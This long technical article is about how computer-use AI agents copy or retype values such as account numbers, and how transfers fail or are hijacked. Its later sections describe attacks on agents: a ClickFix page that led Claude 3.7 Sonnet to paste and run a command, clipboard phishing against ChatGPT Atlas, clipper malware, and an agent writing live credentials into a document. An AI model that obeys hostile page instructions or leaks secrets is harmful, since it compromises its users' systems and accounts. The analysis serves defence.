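Shell commands can hide the paste as well as the copy. Li and colleagues classed 33.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's tool calls as work on the graphical interface when they went by tool name, but 62.9 per cent when they also counted the screenshots, clicks and key presses inside shell commands. The model used the shell to control the mouse, keyboard and windows 521 times, though they don't report how many of these were pastes. A reviewer who searched such a trace only for `keypress` actions with Ctrl+V could miss some pastes.

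### Reading the value and typing it

Retyping doesn't need the clipboard. The model reads the number in a screenshot and sends it back in a `type` action, so the number is in the trace as text.

This route also lets the agent change the value before entering it. Gu and colleagues show their model reading the time of an event in an email and setting an alarm for one hour earlier, which copying alone could not do. Since each request held only one screenshot, the model had to carry the time to the alarm in its own text. *ProSoftArena* lets the model write notes to itself for later steps, and the prompt suggests using them to store text that the model will type later. A trace with such notes shows the text as the model read it, before it typed anything.

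A model that retypes text can read the characters from an accessibility tree if the PDF viewer exposes them. With screenshots alone, it has to recognise the digits in an image, which may have been shrunk. HybridCUA limits the model to three screenshots, and because retyping takes fewer steps than copying, the invoice can still be among them when the model types. By then, however, the invoice screenshot has been reduced to half its original width and height, so small print has lost three quarters of its pixels.

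The `type` action doesn't record where the number came from. The model might have read 2041 7733 in the invoice or an earlier message, or misremembered a number from either, and the action would look the same.

A `type` action in the trace may not record actual typing, because a harness can carry it out by placing the text on the clipboard and pressing Ctrl+V. This method handles Chinese characters and is faster for long passages. WeaveBench's `type` tool evidently doesn't use it, since pasting would have entered the Chinese name, and HybridCUA's tool simulates key presses. LLaDA-UI's prompt describes the action only as entering text in the active field, which fits either method.

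If `type` works by pasting, it overwrites the clipboard without the trace showing it. Suppose the agent copies the invoice reference, uses `type` to enter the account number, and then presses Ctrl+V in the reference field. The reference appears if `type` sends key presses, but if it pastes and doesn't restore the old contents, the account number appears a second time. A reviewer would have to read the harness's code to find the cause, because the trace contains no copy that would explain it.

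### Exact copies that nobody reads

Copying from the PDF viewer preserves characters that a model might confuse. This is more useful for an international account number, where a letter O can appear near a zero, than for eight plain digits. But the copy reproduces the text stored in the PDF, which isn't always the text on the page. In a scanned invoice, the stored text comes from character-recognition software, which can also misread a digit.

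If the agent highlights the customer number instead of the account number, it will paste the wrong number exactly, and no step requires the model to notice the error. Typing requires the model to produce the number itself, so the reviewer can compare the typed digits with the invoice in frame 1 without guessing what the clipboard contained. But the model may mistype the number as 2041 7738, which looks just as plausible in the field.

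Retyping becomes a worse choice as the text gets longer. Suppose a model reproduces each character correctly 9,999 times out of 10,000, and its errors are independent. It would type eight digits without a mistake 99.92 per cent of the time (0.9999⁸), but a 100-line document of 5,000 characters only about 61 per cent of the time (0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰). These numbers are not a forecast, because real errors cluster around poor images and similar-looking characters, but retyping a long document is clearly a bad idea.

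The agent in the Joplin task avoided most of this trade-off by printing the file before copying it. The paste was exact, and the text was in the trace. An agent copying from the invoice could similarly write down the account number it sees before pressing Ctrl+C. If the field then showed different digits, the model or a reviewer could spot the mismatch, even after the invoice had dropped out of the model's input.

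## How wrong values get into forms

The digits in a payment form can differ from those on the invoice even when the trace shows a copy followed by a paste. This section lists accidental failures in the order they can occur during a transfer. The next section covers deliberate changes to the clipboard.

### Selecting the wrong text

A drag that ends slightly early misses the last digit of the account number, and one that goes too far includes the line break or part of the next line. A double-click normally selects one word, so it would probably select only 2041 because of the space. *OpenCUA* (2025), a paper presenting a family of open computer-use models, reports a similar error in a word processor. To turn the 2 in "H2O" into a subscript, the agent must select only that character, but it often selects extra ones.

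A missing digit makes the highlight in the next screenshot only slightly shorter. After the paste, the field shows 2041 773, and a reviewer has to count the digits to notice the error. Checking the number of digits catches this, but it doesn't help if the agent highlights the whole of an eight-digit customer number printed nearby. To catch that, somebody has to compare the field with the number labelled as the bank account on the invoice.

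### Pasting an older value after a failed copy

If a PDF viewer ignores Ctrl+C, the clipboard keeps its old contents, and the agent may paste, for example, 5830 2019, the account number of last month's supplier. This error is harder to spot than a missing digit because the number is complete and belongs to a real account. The screenshots differ from those of a successful copy only in the digits.

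A harness can catch a failed copy before the paste by checking the clipboard's change counter. If the counter has not changed since just before Ctrl+C, the copy probably failed. The harness can also empty the clipboard before each copy, so that a failed copy leaves the field empty instead of filling it with a wrong number. If the agent and the user share a clipboard, this would erase whatever the user had copied.

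Sometimes the agent copies the value and never pastes it. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) sorts the mistakes of 12 agents into types and counts failing to paste copied data as a skipped step. The average success rate was 28.6 per cent on tests with a skipped step, against 45.4 per cent on tests with a typing error, possibly because a skipped step leaves nothing on the screen to correct. If the payment form opens with last month's account number already filled in, skipping the paste produces the same screenshot as pasting that old number from the clipboard.

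### Pasting into the wrong window or control

*WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of office tasks on Windows, describes an agent that had to move data from Excel to Word. The agent copied the data but failed to switch applications, and pasted it back into the Excel spreadsheet. The paper attributes this to unstable window focus: the model didn't confirm which window was active before it used the clipboard. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), which tests agents as an aid for blind users, reports similar errors when agents were told to copy a chart from Excel into Word. They often copied the chart without switching to Word, or pasted it in the wrong place.

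If an agent pastes into Excel instead of Word, the next screenshot should reveal the mistake, because Word is not in front. But if the paste lands on the cells the data came from, the sheet looks unchanged, and a model that predicted a successful paste may interpret the screenshot as confirming it.

The wrong control can also have focus inside the right window. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that opened the correct box for writing a post but typed without giving it focus. The text went into Firefox's find bar, and the box stayed empty. The agent saw this and repeated the same action. In the payment example, the screenshot would show an empty account field and eight digits in a narrow bar at the edge of the window. A harness can prevent this by checking in the browser which control has focus before it pastes. Reading the account field afterwards would also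 catch the error.

### Putting the right value in the wrong row

Many offices collect payments in a spreadsheet before sending them to the bank. If an agent pastes an account number one row too low, the number is copied correctly but sits beside the wrong supplier. In the screenshot, the column of numbers looks plausible, and the supplier's name may have scrolled out of view. If the agent continues down the sheet, every later number is also one row off.

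An agent can also take a value from the wrong source. Hu and colleagues asked for the wage from the most recent tax return on file. One agent reached a page listing the 2024 and 2023 returns and opened the 2023 one. The click worked and the document was the right type, but the year was wrong. Using the wrong period, record or set of objects caused 8.1 per cent of the 619 failures they labelled.

A program that checks account numbers should look up the supplier in each row and compare the number with that supplier's invoice. If it only tests whether each number appears on some invoice, a column that has shifted by one row will pass.

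### Conversion on arrival

Text pasted correctly into the right field can still end up as a different value, because the destination interprets the characters. The table lists some common cases.

| Copied value | Destination | Next screenshot | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00417733 | Spreadsheet cell with default formatting | 417733 | Count the digits |
| 2041 7733, with its space | Web field that holds eight characters | 2041 773 | Count the digits |
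| 03/04/2026, meaning 3 April | Spreadsheet with US settings | 3/4/2026, stored as 4 March | Compare day, month and year separately |
| 1.250 from a German invoice, meaning 1,250 euros | Amount field with English settings | 1.25 or 1.250 | Compare the amount with the invoice total as a number |
| A cell containing `=B7*1.2` | Another spreadsheet | A different total, or an error | Read the cell's formula |

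Excel also keeps only 15 significant digits. If it stores a 16-digit reference as a number, the last digit becomes zero.

The effect of a line break depends on whether the text is pasted or typed. Under the HTML standard, a single-line text field removes line breaks from its value, so pasting an account number with a trailing line break into a web form is normally harmless. If the harness types the same text with simulated key presses, the line break becomes a press of the Enter key, which submits many forms. The next screenshot then shows a confirmation page or a list of missing fields, and the account number may no longer be visible. Preventing the submission requires removing line breaks before the harness types the text.

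An input method can also corrupt typed text, as Li and colleagues observed in WindowsWorld. Their agents typed with simulated key presses on machines that used a Chinese input method, which treats Latin letters as pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese sounds, and converts them into Chinese characters. The input method intercepted the key presses, so attempts to open files failed and text came out garbled. In a Python script, some words of the code came out in Chinese. The wrong characters appear in the next screenshot, so this error is easier to see than most.

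Some fields accept a value only after a further step, such as choosing an entry from a list of suggestions. *Anchor* (2026) tests agents on business software and finds that those working from screenshots tend to save half-edited orders. These agents can't reliably tell whether a cell, date picker or suggestion box has accepted the intended value. Reopening the saved order and reading it would show whether it had.

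### Why a low success rate is not a copy-error rate

WindowsWorld is the most direct test of work across applications. Li and colleagues built 181 tasks around 16 occupations and 17 Windows programs, and about 78 per cent of the tasks involve at least two programs. In one, the agent computes a growth rate from a spreadsheet, enters the results in a Word report and emails it. A vision model judged whether each run reached the required end state and whether it passed intermediate checkpoints, about five per task.

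The abstract reports a success rate below 21 per cent on tasks across several applications, but the best figure in the results table, 20.4 per cent, is an average over all tasks, including those in a single program. The system with that score, a preview of Gemini 3 Flash that received screenshots and the accessibility tree, completed 17.5 per cent of the sequential tasks across programs and 14.0 per cent of those that also required conditional reasoning.

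Li and colleagues compared two sets of tasks that each needed about 11 actions. The success rate was 46 per cent for tasks within one program and 14 per cent for tasks across several, so length alone doesn't explain the difficulty of working across programs. They conclude that the main obstacles are switching between programs and keeping track of the task. Frequent transfer errors could explain the gap, but so could agents forgetting instructions after switching windows.

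The success rate doesn't measure how often a copied value arrives wrong, because a task fails if any part of it fails, including parts that involve no copying. When Gemini 3 Flash worked from screenshots alone, 23 per cent of its runs across several programs missed the first checkpoint. In the published examples, that checkpoint is opening a file or web page, which comes before anything is copied. An agent could also transfer every value correctly and then fail to send a required email.

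The models in that test date from late 2025, and newer ones complete more long tasks. Hu and colleagues cite a September 2026 leaderboard for OSWorld 2.0, whose typical task takes more than 300 tool calls. The best agent completed 44.3 per cent of the tasks in full, and the best score with partial credit was 77.7 per cent. These figures don't measure transfers separately either.

### What error rates are known

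No agent study appears to isolate transfer errors. Studies that classify failures spread transfer errors across other categories. Of the 12 types Hu and colleagues use, a bad transfer could count as wrong text or parameters (5.8 per cent of failures), a misread detail (5.8 per cent) or an action that landed in the wrong place (6.0 per cent). These are shares of failed runs, so they don't give the chance that a transfer goes wrong. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) divides 80 failures of a screen-based agent into only two groups, problems carrying out the workflow and problems finding controls.

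Form-filling benchmarks don't show how often transfer errors put wrong values into forms. *FormFactory* (2025) counts a value as correct if it appears anywhere in the model's output, even if the agent never entered it in the right field. *FormGym* (2025) reports 21.1 per cent accuracy for Claude Computer Use, but that figure covers the whole task of reading and completing a form, and the model is now old.

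The closest production figure comes from a healthcare voice agent that fills in forms from conversations, described in *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026). Human reviewers rechecked a sample of calls in two periods of late 2025 and corrected 0.117 and 0.17 per cent of the fields. The developer ran this audit itself, and the system didn't use a clipboard.

Misreading is a large source of error for agents that read a number and retype it. In *TreasuryQA Bench*, Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents for exact figures from scanned US Treasury records. Misread digits caused 36 per cent of the failures, and more than a quarter of the wrong numbers differed from the right one in a single digit. Misreadings affected 7 per cent of answers on clear scans and 56 per cent on very blurry ones. The questions were weighted towards faint figures, so an ordinary invoice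 should be easier to read.

Human error rates provide a rough comparison for agents. *Thinking is Bad* (2008), a review of research on human error, puts the error rate for simple mechanical actions such as typing at 0.2 to 0.5 per cent. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, a meta-analysis, finds errors in 0.29 per cent of fields when one person enters the data and 0.14 per cent when the data are entered twice. The rate rose to 6.57 per cent when people had to find the values in medical records. Finding the right value therefore seems to cause far more errors than typing it, which is a reason to worry as much about agents selecting the wrong text or row as about them mistyping.

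Error rates vary widely between projects. In *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa*, double entry found errors in 0.02 per cent of values at one site and 2.12 per cent at another. In *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart*, six of 1,100 manually entered values were wrong. Two of those were medical record numbers, where one wrong digit can identify the wrong person, as with account numbers. None of these studies measured copying and pasting, which avoids typing errors but adds the risk of pasting old clipboard contents.

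### A small error rate over 1,200 payments

Suppose an agent makes 1,200 transfers a year, each with a 0.2 per cent chance of delivering a wrong account number. This rate is illustrative and comes from the lower end of the human range. The expected number of errors is 1,200 × 0.002 = 2.4 a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.998¹²⁰⁰, or about 91 per cent.

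An agent with a tenth of the error rate would still have a 21 per cent chance of making at least one error. Reducing that chance to below 5 per cent would require an error rate of no more than about one in 23,000 transfers.

Treating errors as independent is a strong assumption, because a slipped row can spoil a whole batch. If the agent instead works in 60 batches of 20 payments, and each batch has a 0.2 per cent chance of being entirely wrong, the expected number of wrong payments is still 2.4, but the chance of any error in the year falls to about 11 per cent. Any error would then affect at least 20 payments.

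### Why a valid account number can still be wrong

Many payment forms test account numbers with a checksum, a calculation that the digits of every valid number must satisfy. Suppose the bank multiplies the eight digits by 3, 7, 1, 3, 7, 1, 3 and 7, adds the results, and accepts only totals divisible by 11. The number on the invoice passes:

2×3 + 0×7 + 4×1 + 1×3 + 7×7 + 7×1 + 3×3 + 3×7 = 99

If the agent types 2041 7738, the last product rises from 21 to 56 and the total becomes 134, which is not divisible by 11, so the form rejects the number. This rule catches every single-digit error because such an error changes the total by the multiplier times the difference between the correct and incorrect digits. Since 11 is prime and divides neither factor, it can't divide their product.

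If the agent pastes old clipboard contents, the form may receive another supplier's account number, such as 5830 2019. This number passes the checksum because its checksum total, 154, is a multiple of 11. The checksum can't reject it, since the bank issued it to a real customer under the same rule. International account numbers use a stronger test based on division by 97, but another supplier's number passes that too.

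Comparing the field with the invoice catches both errors. A program reads the account field after the paste, extracts the number beside the bank-account label on the invoice, removes spaces from both and compares them digit by digit. Neither 2041 7738 nor 5830 2019 matches the invoice's 2041 7733. The program has to check the field against the invoice, not the clipboard, because the clipboard and the field match after a stale paste.

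Checking entered data against its source is an old part of clerical work. *JobBench* (2026) bases one of its tasks on an official description of data-entry work, which includes comparing data with source documents or re-entering it to find errors. Re-entry is the weaker check because both entries can contain the same mistake. In *Digitization of Historical Data from Somalia’s Last Smallpox Outbreaks 1976-1977*, researchers transcribed a PDF twice, compared the versions with a script and corrected the differences. A final check against the PDF still found errors in 1.01 per cent of the values, down from 1.60 per cent after the first round.

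A model asked to read the invoice again can repeat the original mistake. Tambi and colleagues ran each agent three times on each question, and in 72 cases an agent gave the same wrong number all three times. It is safer to use text extracted from the PDF, if the invoice has a reliable text layer, and to compare the values with ordinary code. When Tambi and colleagues used a language model as the judge, it accepted 32 wrong answers, most of them off by one digit, even though it had the correct answers.

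A mismatch should also stop the payment, because an agent may ignore it. In 30 of the failed answers that Tambi and colleagues examined, the agent's own calculation pointed to the right figure, but the agent reported the wrong figure printed in the document. An agent could also submit the payment before it notices the mistake. Hu and colleagues found that a median of 17 steps passed before an error became evident.

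The value shown in a field may differ from the value the system stores. In *LiveUIBench* (2026), a user asked for a record's priority to be set to "medium", and the interface showed "normal". Separate reads of the saved record returned "low", even after the page was refreshed and reopened. Before anyone approves a payment, the harness should therefore repeat the comparison on the saved draft.

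## How clipboard contents get replaced before an agent pastes

An attacker who changes the clipboard after an agent copies an account number can redirect a payment without altering the invoice or the form. A clipboard replacement is any change to the clipboard's contents between copy and paste that neither the user nor the agent intended. In pastejacking, a web page puts text on the clipboard other than what the visitor selected or saw. A clipper is malware that monitors the clipboard and replaces valuable text, typically a payment address, with the attacker's.

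A page can do this in two ways, so there are three mechanisms to tell apart.

| | Who writes to the clipboard | When | What the next screenshot shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copy | A script on the page the agent copies from | At Ctrl+C | The original text, still highlighted |
| Button | A script on a page the agent visits | At the agent's click | Whatever the page displays |
| Clipper | A program on the computer | Shortly after any copy | No change |

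### Pages that alter a copy

Suppose the supplier publishes its bank details on a web page, and an attacker has added a script to that page. The agent highlights the supplier's account number, 2041 7733, and presses Ctrl+C, but the script puts the attacker's account number, 6612 9056, on the clipboard instead. The payment form accepts the attacker's number because its checksum total, 187, is divisible by 11.

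It's unclear how often this happens. W3C's sample code replaces a selection in the same way, so the mechanism works. But recent threat reports focus on buttons and malware, and none of those discussed below documents a site that altered text someone had highlighted.

### Buttons that load the clipboard

Most documented pastejacking now occurs in ClickFix attacks, in which a fake security check or error message persuades visitors to paste a command into their computer and run it. Help Net Security's *ClickFix is changing the economics of social engineering* (2026), which reports an analysis by the security company ReversingLabs, describes how a script on the page puts the command on the clipboard before the visitor sees any instructions, so the visitor pastes text they never selected. Criminals sell complete kits for $250 a month, or up to $1,800 for a lifetime licence, and buyers don't need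 to know how to write malware.

Several security companies have tried to measure ClickFix:

- Microsoft's Digital Defense Report 2025, as SC Media summarises it, found that attackers first got in through ClickFix in 47 per cent of attacks and through phishing in 35 per cent.
- The security company Huntress attributed 53 per cent of malware loader activity to ClickFix-style tricks, according to ITPro's *Opera browser thinks it has the solution to stopping ClickFix malware attacks*. A loader is a program that brings in other malware.
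- ReliaQuest found that ClickFix led malware delivery from March to May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique*.
- Netskope Threat Labs' *ClickFix* ranks it first worldwide, but with a fall of 31 per cent from the previous measuring period.

These percentages can't be combined because the companies count different things, and they measure attacks on people rather than agents. They still show that an agent browsing the open web has a fair chance of encountering such a page. In September 2026, attackers used HBO Max's official Reddit account to push 108 ClickFix ads in 48 hours, according to InfoStealers' *HBO Max ads on a compromised Reddit account exposed a massive PasteSwitch ClickFix operation* (2026). The operation also spreads clippers.

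A web page's "Copy" button could put a false account number on the clipboard as easily as a malicious command. If a supplier's page shows the account number 2041 7733 beside the button, a hostile script can write 6612 9056 to the clipboard instead.

### Clippers

A clipper works no matter which pages the agent visits. Microsoft (2026) describes one that has infected Windows computers since February 2026 through disguised shortcut files on USB sticks. Hive Pro's *ClipXDaemon Clipboard Attack* (2026) covers a clipper for Linux desktops that run X11, where any program can read the clipboard. Check Point Research's *From Stars to Upvotes* (2026) describes a third, for Windows and macOS, that was hidden in trading bots and gambling "predictors". Browser extensions can do the same, and Fadilpašić's *This malicious Google Notes extension just wants to sneakily steal all your crypto* (2026) reports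 an example from July.

All four target cryptocurrency. Check Point Research lists the patterns searched for by the clipper it describes, and each requires at least 27 characters, so the malware would not replace 2041 7733. But some of the patterns are loose. The Stellar pattern accepts a G followed by 26 to 40 letters or digits. A Greek international account number begins with GR and has 27 characters, so it matches if the agent copies it without spaces. If the malware applies the pattern as printed, the agent would paste a cryptocurrency address into the bank's form, which would reject it.

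A clipper that targets bank transfers would need a pattern that matches account numbers and an account to receive the money. Opening a bank account under a false name is harder than generating a wallet address, which may explain why the recent reports describe only clippers that target cryptocurrency.

Some clippers choose a replacement address that resembles the original. The one Microsoft analysed replaces an older type of Bitcoin address with one that has the same first two characters. This is a weak disguise because every address of that type begins with 1, so only the second character has to match. *EthClipper* (2021) describes malware, built by researchers to study the problem, that matches characters at both the start and the end of an address. The paper explains that many users check only a few characters at the start and sometimes a few at the end.

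Ethereum addresses use 16 different characters, so an attacker must generate about 16ᴺ addresses to find one that matches in N chosen places. Matching four characters takes about 65,000 attempts, and matching eight takes about 4.3 billion. An agent or reviewer who compares only the end of an address visible in a narrow field is checking characters that are much easier to match than the whole address.

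The clipper described by Check Point Research carries more than 15,500 of the attacker's addresses, about 15,000 of them for Bitcoin. The attacker often seems to replace an address after a theft, which makes the total stolen hard to calculate. The number of victims is also uncertain. GitHub recorded just over 5,000 downloads, but a download isn't a confirmed infection. SourceForge, another download site, recorded 44,485, but that count is probably inflated because most of the downloads came from Android devices, and the attacker offered no Android version.

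Known clipper revenues are modest. *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (2023) estimates that one clipper operation earned $130,166 in just over three years and that another earned $942. Both estimates cover only Bitcoin and predate the clippers described here.

### Why agents give a clipper time to act

A clipper has to change the clipboard between the copy and the paste. Microsoft's example checks the clipboard about every 500 milliseconds, and ClipXDaemon checks every 200. If a paste follows the copy after *t* milliseconds and the clipper checks every *P* milliseconds, the chance of a check in that interval is *t*/*P*, up to a maximum of 1. A script that pastes 100 milliseconds after copying would therefore escape Microsoft's example about 80% of the time and ClipXDaemon 50% of the time.

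Most agents are much slower, usually taking several seconds to paste. After Ctrl+C, the harness takes a screenshot and waits for the model to choose the next action, and the agent still has to switch windows and click in the account field. Either clipper would almost certainly check the clipboard before the agent pastes. Being faster would hardly help an agent against Check Point Research's clipper, because Windows notifies that clipper of every clipboard change.

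This timing can mislead anyone investigating a wrong payment. If they repeat the transfer with a fast script, the script may paste the right address, and they may blame the model for an error the malware caused.

### A ClickFix page that worked on Claude

In May 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger presented a ClickFix page designed for agents instead of people. *AI ClickFix*, a post on his blog Embrace the Red, describes a test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet was operating a Linux desktop and came to a page with a button. When the model clicked the button, a script copied a command to the clipboard. The page then displayed instructions, and the model followed them by opening a terminal, pasting the command and running it. PromptRiskDB's *AI ClickFix*, a record of the case in a public database, classes it as an exercise and notes that the command only opened the Calculator app.

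Rehberger writes that the attack reproduced well and that the model rarely refused, but he doesn't say how many times he tried it. The post includes no reply from Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

In another version, the command appeared as text on the page and the agent typed it into the terminal. According to Embrace the Red, that also worked fairly well. The attack therefore didn't depend on the hidden clipboard, because the model would run a command it could read. But when the agent pastes the command, a reviewer can read it only if a later screenshot shows it still on screen in the terminal.

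### A link that Atlas left for the user

The second demonstration harms the user instead of the agent. In October 2025, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator tested ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, which has a mode that lets an agent take over the browsing. Android Authority's *OpenAI's Atlas browser has a security flaw that could expose your private info* (2025) reports that he changed his own website so that clicking any button copied a phishing link to the clipboard. The agent clicks a button during its task. Later, the user opens a new tab, pastes what they believe they copied, and arrives at a fake sign-in page.

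The hacker says the agent has learned to recognise hostile instructions in the text it reads, but the link was inside the button's code, so the agent never saw it. This is plausible, since clicking such a button looks the same in a screenshot as any other click. The damage also comes after the agent has finished, so even a complete trace of its session may not include the paste.

OpenAI responded to Nolan's (2025) request for comment for *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* by referring her to a statement by Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer. Stuckey called prompt injection, in which hostile text gives a model instructions, an unsolved security problem. He listed safeguards such as training the model to ignore these instructions, systems that detect attacks, and a "Watch Mode" that keeps the user aware of what the agent does on sensitive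 sites.

Most of that doesn't address the clipboard demonstration, because the button gave the model no instruction to ignore. A user who watched the agent would also have seen only an ordinary click. Blocking the attack falls to the browser, which could stop the agent's clicks from changing the user's clipboard or restore the old contents when the agent finishes. (A separate clipboard for the agent would have the same effect.)

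Like Rehberger's, this demonstration comes with a video but no success rate. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of either test on a 2026 model. That matters more for Rehberger's attack, since a newer model might refuse to run the command. The Atlas result depends less on the model, because any agent that clicks the button will replace the clipboard contents unless the browser prevents it.

### AutoRedClaw lists the problem but doesn't isolate it

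*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a systematic test. Its system generates attacks on assistants such as OpenClaw, which keep instructions and memories between sessions, and builds the files and web pages needed to try those attacks. One of its 12 attack strategies, "Clipboard and Dataflow Confusion", covers transfers in which information reaches the wrong destination or hidden content travels along with the visible data. These transfers include uploads, autofill and file selection as well as copy and paste, so a case can belong to this strategy without involving the clipboard.

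Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 330 cases from the generated attacks. Average success rates exceeded 60 per cent on OpenClaw, Nanobot and OpenAI's Codex, three of the seven harnesses they tested. These averages combine all 12 strategies, so they don't measure clipboard replacement on its own, and 300 of the cases test whether an attacker can plant instructions in the assistant's stored files or exploit instructions already there. The paper discusses the rates for two other strategies, misleading interfaces and poisoned memory, but not for clipboard replacement.

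The benchmark would probably also miss an attack like the one on Atlas. It checks files and application records after the run to determine whether an attack succeeded, and a link left on the clipboard changes neither.

### User-gesture rules and browser settings

Browsers generally require a user gesture before a page can write to the clipboard, but an agent's click usually counts as one. Both demonstrations began with such a click. In browsers that enforce it, the rule stops a page from changing the clipboard while the agent is only reading the page. It doesn't stop a clipper installed on the computer, because the clipper doesn't go through the browser.

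Turning off clipboard access for web pages is a stricter option. SciVision's *Enhancing OS clipboard security* lists settings for this in Firefox, Chrome, Edge and Safari, and warns that they can break Google Docs and other online editors. An office could accept that risk for an agent that only fills in payment forms. The Firefox setting disables clipboard events, which should prevent pages from altering what is copied, but a button can write to the clipboard directly without those events. Anyone using the setting should test it against both methods.

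### Warnings when something is pasted into a terminal

Apple's macOS now scans commands pasted into Terminal and warns the user before they run. According to Infosecurity Magazine, attackers responded by directing victims to Script Editor, another Mac program that can run commands.

Such a warning appears in the agent's screenshot, so the model and any reviewer can see that something was wrong. But the model may still dismiss it, particularly if the hostile page contains instructions on what to click next. The harness would do better to stop and ask the user when the warning appears. None of this protects a payment form, because the attacker's account number looks as harmless as the supplier's.

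### Inspecting the contents before the paste

Opera's Paste Protect feature checks earlier, when a page tries to put something on the clipboard. It blocks anything that looks harmful and notifies the user, who can exempt particular sites. ITPro gives no detection rate. The feature could stop a page like Rehberger's before the agent reached the terminal. But a filter for commands is unlikely to block 6612 9056, and a check on what web pages write won't catch a program that changes the clipboard afterwards.

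A harness could instead read the clipboard just before each paste and give the text to the model. In the Atlas demonstration, the agent could then have noticed the link. But this also puts an attacker's text in the model's input, where it may act as an instruction. The model may still use hostile text that it sees, as happened with Rehberger's visible command.

If the harness reads the clipboard immediately after Ctrl+C, it may find the correct address before a clipper replaces it a fraction of a second later. Even a check just before the paste leaves a short gap in which the address can be replaced.

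On Windows, the harness can also look for signs of a replacement by checking which window owns the clipboard. The clipper that Check Point Research described creates a hidden window, empties the clipboard and fills it again. After a copy from the PDF viewer, the owner should be the viewer's window, but after the replacement it normally won't be. This check works even if the clipper acts before the harness can record the change counter, but it can raise false alarms because legitimate clipboard programs may also rewrite the contents.

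### Comparing the pasted value with its source

The check for stale pastes, which compares the account field with its source, also catches all three kinds of replacement because it doesn't depend on how the number changed. The code must compare every character, since a lookalike address matches the real one in its first and last few.

This check has nothing to compare the pasted text with if the agent never copied it, as in Rehberger's test. The harness can refuse such a paste unless the task calls for it.

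The comparison also fails if the attacker has changed the source. Gallagher (2026), in *ClickFix moves into the browser*, describes a campaign, tracked by Cisco's security group Talos, that loads code from a public Google spreadsheet into the victim's browser session. According to SC Media's *Cisco Talos warns of ClickFix attacks using trusted services*, victims paste the first piece of code into Chrome themselves, and the code it fetches can change the cryptocurrency deposit addresses they see. Talos traced at least $10,000 in Bitcoin to 49 addresses.

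If an attacker had altered the deposit address on a page, an agent that copied it would paste exactly what the page displayed, and the money would go to the attacker. Detecting this requires a record from outside the altered page, such as the account number the company used for the supplier's last payment or one the supplier has confirmed by telephone.

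## How passwords and private data leak through the clipboard

An attacker can steal a password just by reading the clipboard right after an agent copies it. For example, an agent may have to sign in to the bank's website before it can open the payment form, so it copies the password from the office's password manager and pastes it into the sign-in page. An agent that sets up software may do the same with an API key. This is a long string that lets a program use an online service, and it usually works for whoever holds it.

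### Where a copied password can remain

The agent needs the password for a few seconds, but copies of it can outlast the payment.

| Place | How the password gets there | How long it can stay |
|---|---|---|
| Clipboard | The agent copies it | Until another copy replaces it or a program clears it |
| Clipboard history | The history saves it, unless the password manager marked it as an item to skip | Until the history drops it |
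| The user's other devices | A sync feature such as Apple's Universal Clipboard shares it | Depends on each device |
| Another program | The program reads the clipboard | As long as the program keeps it |
| Destination | The agent pastes it | Seconds in a sign-in form, years in a document or message |
| The model's context | The harness returns the text, or a screenshot shows it | Until the harness drops that part of the session |

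If an agent copies and pastes a password with Ctrl+C and Ctrl+V, and the password manager displays only dots, the password doesn't enter the model's input. It would enter the input if the harness gave the model the clipboard text before each paste to guard against clipboard replacement. For passwords, the harness can instead compare the copied text with the current clipboard text in its own code and tell the model only whether they match.

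Once a secret is in the model's context, it can reappear in unrelated work, even if the clipboard has been cleared. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes 15 test tasks of this kind. In one pattern, the agent reads credentials to debug a database connection. Later in the same conversation, the user asks for an onboarding document that gives the database host, and the agent writes the live credentials into it.

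Three kinds of leak need different defences: another program can read the clipboard, the agent can paste a secret into the wrong place, or the agent can deliberately include information that the task doesn't call for.

### Programs that read the clipboard

On Windows and X11, any desktop program can read the clipboard, and an extension inside one of those programs may be able to read it too. In *Protect Your Secrets*, Liu, Tantithamthavorn and Li (2024) studied 27,261 extensions for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, downloaded in September 2023. Visual Studio Code prevented extensions from reading each other's input boxes, but any extension could call `env.clipboard.readText()` to get the current clipboard text without the user's consent.

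One ChatGPT extension with more than 667,000 installs asked users to enter an OpenAI API key in a text box. Because the key is long, people usually copy it from OpenAI's website, so a hostile extension that kept checking the clipboard could steal it.

Liu and colleagues found 620 extensions that collected credentials through input boxes. Their total of 2,325 extensions, or 8.5 per cent, also includes those that exposed credentials in other ways, such as by keeping secrets in settings that every extension can read. Both figures count extensions that put credentials at risk, not actual thefts. A theft would also require the user to install a hostile extension, but such an extension could pass the marketplace's vetting, which approved the researchers' own demonstration extensions. The data are three years old, so the figures may have changed.

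An agent often leaves a copied password on the clipboard for several seconds before pasting it. This delay helps programs that read the clipboard, just as it helps clippers, which replace its contents. Reading is harder to detect than replacement because it normally changes neither the contents nor the change counter, so the agent still pastes the correct password and the sign-in succeeds.

Phone makers have narrowed this access. According to Android Developers' *Secure Clipboard Handling*, apps running in the background could read the clipboard before Android 10, but not in later versions. An app can also flag copied data as sensitive so that Android hides it in the keyboard's preview. The documentation warns that, without the flag, a hostile app could capture the preview in a screenshot. An agent's harness also takes screenshots, so an unflagged password could reach the model and the trace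 even if the agent pasted it only into a field that displays dots.

### Passwords pasted into the wrong place

A password left on the clipboard can leak when a later copy fails. Suppose the agent pastes a password to sign in to the bank, then returns to the invoice to copy the payment reference. If that copy fails, the next Ctrl+V puts the password in the reference field as readable text. If the agent then submits the payment, the supplier may see the password on its bank statement. Even if the agent notices and deletes the password, a script on the page could already have read it, and the screenshot still shows it.

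Pasting the wrong text into a password field is harder to notice than the reverse, because the field shows only dots. If the copy command failed in the password manager, the agent may have pasted 2041 7733 from an earlier payment. Including the space, that appears as nine dots, as would any nine-character password.

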